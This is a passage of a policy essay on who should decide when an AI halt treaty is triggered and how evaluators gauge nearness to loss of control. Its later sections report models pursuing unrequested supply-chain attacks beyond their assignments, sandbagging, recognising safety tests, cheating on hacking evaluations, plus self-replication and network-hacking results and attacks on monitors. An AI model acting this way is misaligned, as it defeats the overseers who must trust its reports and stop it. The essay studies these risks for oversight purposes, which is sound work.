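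Governments' reluctance to give security clearances to their rivals' citizens is a harder problem. MIRI proposes that inspectors look at the sensitive data in person at the developer's secure site, which would log everything they opened. This might be enough to check what a run contains, but testing for hidden aims takes much more freedom to experiment with the model, and the host country would be supervising the experiments.

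### Why one agency might be worse

Building the agency could take years. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He would rather enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. MIRI's own precedents support him on timing. The START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks between two countries. The non-proliferation treaty at least had the IAEA to carry out its inspections, but AI has no equivalent. MIRI itself expects the United States and China to first set up secure channels, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later sign binding limits.

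In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, argues that governments can move fast in a crisis. She cites the International Energy Agency, which followed the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Neither is a close parallel to an AI halt treaty. The energy agency's founders were oil-importing countries on the same side of the crisis, and the task force began as a G7 project. Neither body needed rivals to let inspectors into their most valuable companies. Her article also gives a reason to doubt that quick agreements last. The OECD agreed a 15% minimum tax on large companies in 2021, and Trump withdrew the United States from it as soon as he returned to office.

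Diplomacy would slow any such treaty, and a new agency would also need time to hire. To cover the world, the ISIA would need at least the hundreds of auditors that Stein and colleagues estimate for one large jurisdiction. The obvious places to recruit them are the British institute and the few others that run their own tests, so a new agency would begin by weakening the institutes that now do this work. A fixed cap eases the shortage because counting FLOP takes less skill than judging a model, but deciding whether to pause a run for worrisome behaviour requires the same scarce skill that the institutes have.

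Large members might also capture the agency. The ISIA's five permanent seats are a smaller risk than its funding, since their holders could be outvoted. Members would contribute on a scale derived from the UN's, on which the United States and China each pay about a fifth of the budget. Unless the council capped their shares, either could cause a large shortfall by not paying. In MIRI's later agreement, the two countries openly control the agency. If they are going to control it anyway, they could inspect each other directly, which Scher points out is how American and Soviet nuclear treaties worked. But everyone else would then rely on two governments that might both prefer to keep training.

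### A small secretariat with the institutes as its testers

A hybrid could keep the single decision-maker without hiring hundreds of testers. The treaty would create a secretariat of perhaps a few dozen specialists, with a director whom the members appoint and can remove only by a large majority. The secretariat would decide whether the treaty's trigger had been met, using evidence supplied by the institutes.

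For each training run above the threshold, the new body would pick at least two institutes, one of them from outside the developer's country. The institutes would run the same tests separately and send their full records to the secretariat, which would compare them, order repeat tests where the results differed, and decide. Kenya's institute could write tests without having to run the models. A government could still pressure its own institute, but it would gain less because the secretariat would also have the second institute's results.

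The OPCW already works in a similar way. It has a small central laboratory and sends inspection samples to at least two laboratories in its member states. These laboratories must pass regular tests to stay on its list. But a laboratory can analyse a trace of nerve agent without acquiring a weapon, while an institute that receives a model's weights has the model itself. The institutes would therefore have to work at the developer's site or through a secure connection, and the developer's government could block either form of access.

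MIRI's later agreement partly follows this design. It requires each signatory to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions on research, but the technical body tests the models itself. The UN has taken a much smaller step. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the leaders' call and invited experts from safety institutes to engage with the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

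The hybrid would be quicker to set up than the ISIA, because the testers exist and the secretariat could start with staff on loan. It is the most practical way to give an international body a real decision to make. But there would often be few choices for the second institute. For an American model it would usually be the British one, which some members would regard as too close to Washington. For a Chinese model, no foreign institute has the access it would need. The secretariat would also need enough technical expertise to overrule its own testers. For example, the American institute might clear a model while the British one reports that the model hides its intentions when it detects a test. A director with 30 capable researchers could find out who was right, but one with only administrators would have to choose which government to believe.

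## The case for experts who advise and governments that decide

Both the institutes and a new agency would leave the decision to halt with unelected people. Alternatively, experts could report how close the danger is, and governments could decide whether to stop. Many politicians already assume this arrangement. Darren Jones, a former British Cabinet Office minister, called in September 2026 for a multinational treaty on superintelligence because "governments must now step in", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham said the same month that governments, not tech companies, must take the biggest decisions over AI.

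### Why testers should not decide

How near loss of control is is a scientific question that evidence can, at least in principle, answer, but whether it is near enough to justify a halt is a political question, because the answer also depends on what losses a halt would cause, who would bear them and how much risk people are willing to run.

Suppose all the experts agreed that another year of training carried a 1% chance of losing control. A halt is worthwhile if that probability, multiplied by the harm from losing control, is greater than the harm from halting. A government that thinks losing control would be 1,000 times as bad as a year's halt should stop once the risk reaches 0.1%, so it should stop now, while one that thinks it would be only 20 times as bad should continue until the risk reaches 5%. (This assumes that a halt removes the danger entirely. If it only halves the danger, both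 thresholds double.) The two governments accept the same evidence but disagree about how to value medicines that would arrive a year later, a military lead over a rival, or people who haven't been born yet, and being good at testing models gives nobody special authority on those matters.

Testers may also be more candid if their findings don't automatically trigger a halt. An official whose signature would shut down a project worth billions has a reason to wait for better evidence, and may tone down a worrying result in the meantime. An adviser can report a worry early and admit uncertainty about it.

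The two questions are harder to separate than this suggests. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis, because whether the evidence is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand more evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people act on it.

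Jeffrey's answer would suit a halt treaty well if testers could give a credible probability of losing control, but nobody can yet. Testers have to use words like "near" and "significant", and choosing them requires some of the judgment that was supposed to be left to ministers. Still, an expert who helps frame a decision has much less power than one who makes it.

### Governments that sit on a warning

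The obvious objection is that a government can ignore its experts' advice. In October 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, a British government paper stated that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI. The government's own experts thought such a threat highly unlikely, according to City AM's *No10*, so the warning was weak. But three years later Britain still had no law dedicated to AI.

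Climate change is a clearer case. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses climate research, published its first report in 1990, and the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher. But the IPCC's process does tie governments to the science. Scientists write the reports, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates can cut or reword a sentence, but the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, though the charts stayed in the full report. This haggling makes it hard for governments to disown the summary, because they approved it themselves.

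The IPCC leaves it to governments to decide how much warming is too much. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. This is probably the best-known example of experts assessing and governments deciding, and it shows that governments can set a limit and then fail to act on it.

Line-by-line approval would be a poor way to trigger an AI halt. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a round of reports, while a training run can finish in months. Delegates would also be negotiating sentences about particular companies. The American delegation would have a strong reason to object to a line saying that an American model was hiding its aims, and training could continue while they argued.

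Two newer bodies do similar work for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* is written by experts who have full control of its content, so governments cannot edit it. Since late 2025, short updates have appeared between its main editions because the field moves too fast for a yearly report. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which must produce a yearly summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Governments do not have to act on the findings of either body.

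The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) hears a committee of outside experts and then decides alone whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". In June 2022 the committee advised against declaring one for mpox, when there were about 3,000 reported cases. It met again in July, when there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, and could not reach a consensus, with nine members against a declaration and six for it. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency anyway on 23 July.

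A halt treaty might need someone who can act when experts disagree, as they probably will. But Tedros could go against most of his advisers partly because a false alarm would have done little harm, since governments were free to ignore his recommendations. They had largely done so with Covid-19. He declared that emergency on 30 January 2020, and an independent panel that reviewed the pandemic called February a "lost month" because most countries waited to see what would happen.

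The EU's AI Act has the closest existing thing to an alarm for a particular model. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can do this without being asked, and it must give its reasons. The European Commission, which the AI Office belongs to, can then demand documents, evaluate the model, or ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also decide to do nothing, and Article 90 itself sets no deadline for a response.

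British climate law offers a partial remedy. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body, advises the government on limits for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on progress every year. Ministers can reject its advice on a limit but must publish their reasons, and they must answer the yearly report by a fixed date. A halt treaty could work the same way. The experts would publish their warning when they delivered it to governments, leaving out any dangerous details, and each government would have perhaps two weeks to halt the training or explain publicly why it would not. A government could still refuse to halt, but it could not keep the warning secret, and opposition parties, courts and allies would have something specific to challenge.

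### The British letter of November 2026

The most important trial so far of having experts advise and governments decide took place in Britain in late 2026. UK AISI has always been an adviser. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of building evidence on which governments could base policy. When it published its first major report on AI trends in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stressed that the findings were "not intended to make policy recommendations".

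The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated Sunday 29 November. Burnham had called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the day before to ask how worried they were about the pace of progress. On Monday he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, and it was published that afternoon at his request.

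The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" if things go on as they are. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they will be good enough for much more capable systems. They thought recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months".

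Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that the institute based its warning on three years of its own research and on figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. These figures don't mean that AI is running the research, and Anthropic has yet to see a new model developed without people.

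The institute's argument applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and errors those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn what a model can do long after the company does.

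According to Inc. Russia, the institute expects that this use of AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but its researchers admit they don't know when or by how much. Shortages of chips and training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures come from the developers' own assessments. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day as the letter, also says that progress could speed up or slow down.

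Burnham kept the directors' caveat when he quoted them, but the Associated Press story that WSOC-TV carried weakened it from "highly uncertain" to "not certain". Burnham himself told the MPs that "we're at the tipping point". A politician who presents experts' findings also chooses what to present with them. Burnham discussed the letter alongside a cyberattack that had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and which he believed AI tools had enabled. Both are legitimate concerns for a prime minister, but the cyberattack is not evidence that AI is about to escape human control.

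His response had several parts. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries. He also asked the companies to be open about the risks and to work with the institute. Above all, he promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four principles:

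- People keep control of AI, and "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, in areas such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The principle about stepping in is the closest of the four to a conditional halt, but Burnham hasn't said who would step in, what would count as going wrong, or whether training would have to stop. The experts' role is to check, and he wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future, which is also this section's argument.

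Burnham may not have been able to do much about the training runs that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models under American law, and a British order might have reached only some of the work at Google DeepMind. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that his government puts an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, and these limits may be why. Critics want him to use the power he does have. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, says in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of doing business there instead of asking the laboratories for permission.

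The timing is hard to defend. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after the letter. If the institute is right that progress could speed up in 2027, much of what it fears could happen before then. Burnham accepts that the world has to move faster than that, according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and UK AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. But those standards are for discussion, and the drafts that Inc. Russia describes are voluntary. They cover monitoring models, openness about automated research, and risk management.

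One big advantage of the G20 over the institutes' network is that both China and the United States belong to it. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has backed working with Beijing on AI even though she regards it as a security risk. She argued that a model released anywhere could be a danger everywhere, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026). Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" between the powers, as Stanciuc (2026) put it in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*.

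But the G20 decides by consensus, so either country can block the compact. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays Politico's reporting, describes a plan whose form few people know and a British government caught between the laboratories' increasingly dark warnings and an American administration that resists international rules. Politico expects Burnham to avoid any big move in Miami and to start private talks instead. He hopes to repeat what Gordon Brown did in 2009, when Britain last chaired the group and its leaders agreed to tighten financial regulation. Brown had the advantage of a crash that had already happened, while Burnham is asking leaders to act on a forecast whose authors call themselves highly uncertain.

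### The American version

The Trump administration would keep the decision entirely in national hands. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The post takes the constitutional position that one elected leader should judge the danger and answer to the voters for the result.

In practice, Trump has left most of the judging to the companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to evaluate their models internally, bring in outside auditors and give their boards a role in oversight. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor who found a model close to escaping control could tell the company's board, but the accord gives no official the power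 to stop the training.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced days later, is the administration's own source of advice. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and it has 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and the way companies report breaches among its subjects. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027, though the administration could extend the work or hand it to another body. As in Britain, advisers report and an elected leader decides, but an intelligence chief leads the American advisers, while Britain relies on a technical institute that has tested the models for three years.

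A US executive order from late September could cause trouble for a treaty. It tells federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and for now defines the new term as everything that federal law already counts as AI. The law's definition is broad enough to include software that recommends films. A treaty to restrict "superintelligence", as MIRI and most researchers use the word, would need its own definition, or American officials could read it as covering the whole AI industry.

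Keeping the decision national has some advantages. A president can see secret intelligence about rival programmes that no international panel would receive, and can act on it within hours. No foreign inspector needs to see an American company's most valuable model. Defence treaties already allow this discretion. Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member obliges the others to help, but each takes "such action as it deems necessary". Some people in the industry also distrust a single authority. Nik Kairinos, who runs RAIDS AI, told TechRadar that "concentrating responsibility in one single, global body isn't the answer". He would have AI companies scrutinise one another. TechRadar objected that these companies share a huge financial interest in continuing development, which seems right.

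The argument for letting elected leaders decide depends on their having to answer to the people affected. That works for a tax or a road, but if an American company lost control of a model, the people harmed could include Kenyans and Indians, who have no vote in the United States. A Chinese model could also harm people abroad, and even people in China could not vote out the leaders responsible. The bias that makes it hard to trust a country when it declares its own model safe would therefore affect every decision about a halt.

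A treaty in which every state judged for itself would also do little about the fear of being the only one to stop. If the president concluded that an American model was getting too close to loss of control and halted it, China could go on training a similar model while fully complying with the treaty. The president would know this when deciding, and so would every adviser who told him that halting would hand the lead to China.

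## Can anyone tell when loss of control is near?

Whichever body makes the trigger finding will need to judge how close loss of control is, but no test measures that directly. Nobody has yet fully lost control of an AI system, so there are no measurements from the weeks before such an event to compare with today's. Testers instead measure the preconditions. A model would need to work for long periods without help, keep running after its developer tried to switch it off, and get past its developer's containment measures, all against people's wishes. Testers would also need to know how much AI research is done by AI.

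| What a finding would have to measure | Why it matters | Tests at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy over long tasks | A model that needs help every hour won't get far alone | Well-developed tests, but the best models have outgrown them |
| Self-replication | Copies on other people's computers would survive a shutdown | Simplified tests of the separate steps |
| AI's share of AI research | Faster research leaves less time to act | No outside test; companies publish their own figures |
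| Deception | A deceptive model could pass every other test | Experiments, but no reliable test |
| Whether safeguards hold | They decide whether people can still stop a capable model that misbehaves | Good tests against human misuse, few against the model itself |

### The hacking tests

A model trying to escape would probably have to break out of the computers it runs on, so hacking ability is relevant to a halt treaty. UK AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. One of its hardest tests until recently was The Last Ones, a simulated company network whose full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to the institute. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22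 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10.

The Last Ones test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

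Zero Energy, the next test, is much closer to a well-defended network. UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). It simulates the network of a fictional company that keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate groups of Windows machines, signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and runs attack-detection software on each machine. Unlike earlier tests, it had no route planted by the designers for the model to find. The model started on an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login details or hints, and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research systems.

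OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished (an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

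The test also had flaws that made it easier. A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the researchers calling this "a position of assumed compromise". The next version will fix the error and test models from both outside and inside the network. The testers had also switched off the models' own safeguards and one Windows protection that clashed with the simulation, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could get into some British companies' networks on their own. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model also found an unknown flaw in a real,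 widely used database system and wrote a working attack on it.

In all these runs the model was following the testers' instructions. The score doesn't measure whether people are losing control, because an obedient AI could succeed 12 times out of 12 and a disobedient one could fail every time. But it weakens an argument that someone could have made until this autumn, that a model trying to get out of a well-run company network would fail. Now they would have to argue that the company's staff would notice and stop it, which Zero Energy didn't test.

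A finding that triggers a halt is partly a forecast, so the institute's forecast matters more to a treaty than the model's test score. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy cybersecurity test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its staff spent five months building the test, and a model solved it the first time they used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete told The Guardian. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AI hacking ability exceeded UK AISI's forecasts throughout 2026, even though the institute kept revising them upward. The UK government founded the institute in 2023 partly to keep the country from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI. The most experienced government testers underestimated an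 ability they have measured for three years, and the same error in a trigger finding would produce a missed alarm.

Zero Energy also gave no early warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, succeeded in every run it completed. A treaty alarm set at a 50% success rate would have gone off with no intermediate result before it. The jump may be partly an artefact, since UK AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. The Last Ones works better as a warning because it counts steps, so testers could see Opus 4.6 getting halfway before any model finished.

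### Self-replication

RepliBench, which UK AISI published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks that test four abilities a model needs to replicate itself: getting money and computing power, stealing its own weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping that copy running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the testers used the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that lasted. The institute concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of replicating.

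Success rates on UK AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls these tests "simplified", and its tests of AI research are simplified too. This is hard to avoid, because a model that carried out every step for real would have escaped. The institute can therefore show that a model has each of the skills it would need, but it has to judge whether the model could combine them in the real world. The published figures also predate Astra. A model that can get through Zero Energy has probably become better at stealing weights too.

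Self-replication is the item in the table closest to loss of control, since a developer can't switch off copies it can't find. But a test measures only whether a model can copy itself when told to. The institute's 2025 report found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model spontaneously did anything harmful, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

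### What models do without being told

Models misbehaved unprompted in 2026, including in UK AISI's own tests. While comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, the institute found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A follow-up in October examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unapproved supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

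In September the institute also published simulation results on how often this kind of behaviour occurs. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is probably the most useful number any institute has produced for a halt treaty. It measures behaviour that violates instructions, it can be compared across models, and another institute could repeat the test. It rose almost fivefold between one model and its successor. But the models seem to have been using forbidden means to pursue the task they had been given, which falls short of resisting people who try to correct them. The institute was also testing for a kind of misbehaviour it already knew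 about.

Deception is harder to test. UK AISI has studied sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. In late 2025 it ran a game in which one team secretly trained some of five models to underperform and another team tried to identify them using ten detection methods. The second team couldn't do so reliably. Retraining a model on a correct answer did bring out the hidden ability, but that requires much more access to the model than asking it questions. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI says its newer models increasingly recognise safety tests and adapt their answers. UK AISI also tests for sabotage by using models as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and watching whether they undermine safety research. An early round found no confirmed case among four models.

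In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so a score can't be trusted until someone has checked how the model earned it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more text than a person could read. The institute has published Transect, a tool that helps testers find the parts worth reading.

The institute's best evidence on safeguards concerns misuse by people. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's refusals in general, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold, though the testers eventually got past every system's safeguards. Loss of control depends more on whether a developer can catch its own model misbehaving. That is mostly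 the job of monitors, the software that watches what agents do. To find weaknesses, the institute has begun attacking the monitors that AI companies use internally.

UK AISI warned early on that evaluations cannot certify safety, and in its November letter it doubted that present safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. So a treaty that required testers to be convinced a frontier model is safe would probably stop all frontier training, whatever the drafters intended.

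### METR's ceiling

The usual measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, works out how long each takes a skilled person, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half of the time. In METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of about three and a half hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

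METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends heavily on how it does on the remaining few. In June, METR published three different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. If a treaty's halt threshold had fallen between the lowest and the highest, the choice of estimate would have decided whether training stopped.

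Suppose a treaty required a halt when a model's time horizon reached 40 hours, a working week. UK AISI and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, a model at 16 hours would reach 40 in a little over five months, and METR couldn't confirm with its current tasks that it had.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but METR has to know how long people need for them. For a task that takes a month, it would have to pay experts for a month's work or rely on an estimate. Tests can also go out of date while they are being built. According to ITPro, UK AISI earlier found that the length of hacking task AI can complete alone was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling every five months or less. A test that takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, therefore has to be designed for models that can handle tasks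 about twice as long as today's models can, or it will be out of date when it is finished. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that the institute itself is worried that new simulations could be overtaken before it finishes them.

The result also depends on how much computation the testers let the model use. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. UK AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be moving. Two honest institutes using different limits could therefore disagree about the same model, so a treaty would have to set the limit. Even then, the result would show only the minimum the model can do. UK AISI described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta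 Post.

### What only the companies can measure

The best evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from the companies' own records of how they work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) covers the figure that the institute's November letter later relied on. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work. Inc. Russia reports that, by Anthropic's account, more than 90% of its research involves AI substantially, so the 26 percent figure depends a good deal on where Anthropic draws the line between helping and leading.

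OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. According to newer figures in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help and did well at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so neither can be converted into the other.

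The share of research done by AI also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about a third faster. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. (The real gain at 26% is probably larger, because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead.) The share could therefore rise for a long time with little effect on speed and then have a very large one, which makes it hard to choose the level at which a halt should begin. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures because research has other bottlenecks.

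A treaty would change companies' incentives when they report how much of their research AI does. Today a high figure impresses investors. If a high figure could stop its training, a company would want a low one, and could get it without lying by counting more of the work as led by people. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data in the autumn is the closest thing so far to an outside check. UK AISI's tests of simplified AI research measure what a model could do, not how much of a company's research it does.

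OpenAI has offered a measure that might be harder to manipulate. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that in late 2026 the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Base models have been through pretraining only. Perplexity measures how unsure a model is of the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and lower is better. Unlike a pass-or-fail test score, perplexity can keep falling, so it wouldn't hit a ceiling as METR's tasks did. To compare companies, though, someone would need to run every model on the same secret text and allow for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Perplexity would also miss whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, and it measures general ability, from which a deciding body can learn little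 about danger.

### Staff and budgets

UK AISI has roughly tripled its technical staff since May 2024, when it had just over 30. Its budget is around $80 million a year, according to Associated Press figures carried by WSOC-TV. The American institute has $10 million, and the smaller institutes have about that much or less. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years when it launched in November 2024, an average of C$10 million a year, and Australia set aside A$29.9 million to establish its own. The British and American institutes still work together. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

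Running a test costs far less than paying the staff who spend five months building it and then work out what the results mean. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000 at the median price, which any member of the network could afford. The smaller institutes would have trouble hiring even a few such staff, because they compete with companies that spend far more. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. Two people spending at that rate every day would use up the American institute's yearly budget in about seven months.

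So few institutes can build such tests that hardly anyone outside Britain could notice if British staff misjudged something, as they did with Zero Energy.

### Indicators agreed in advance

Governments could settle much of this before anyone has to decide on a halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the American think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. They also want the government to have better information about how far companies have got. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they argue that without preparation now, their preferred way of slowing it would be impossible later. A treaty would need the same kind of preparation for its other indicators.

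The institutes could check whether an indicator works by testing it on past models. They would fix a set of tests, with the same tasks, computing budget and scoring for every model, and run it on models released from 2023 to 2025. Using only those results, they would set the level at which each alarm sounds. Then they would run the tests on the 2026 models, whose behaviour is now partly known. If the alarms sounded for the models that broke into Hugging Face and stayed quiet for models that caused no trouble, the indicators would deserve some trust. If they sounded for every model or for none, a treaty shouldn't rely on them. Developers would have to keep old models available, but the tests would be cheap to run.

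This wouldn't be a perfectly fair trial, because whoever chooses the indicators now knows what happened in 2026 and may pick the ones that fit. Forecasts published in advance can't be fitted to the outcome. Before each major release, every institute could publish how it expects the model to score and how often it expects the model to act outside its instructions. UK AISI's prediction about Zero Energy was a good forecast in this respect, because it was specific enough to be clearly wrong. After a few dozen such forecasts, governments would know which institutes to believe and how far ahead their forecasts are reliable.

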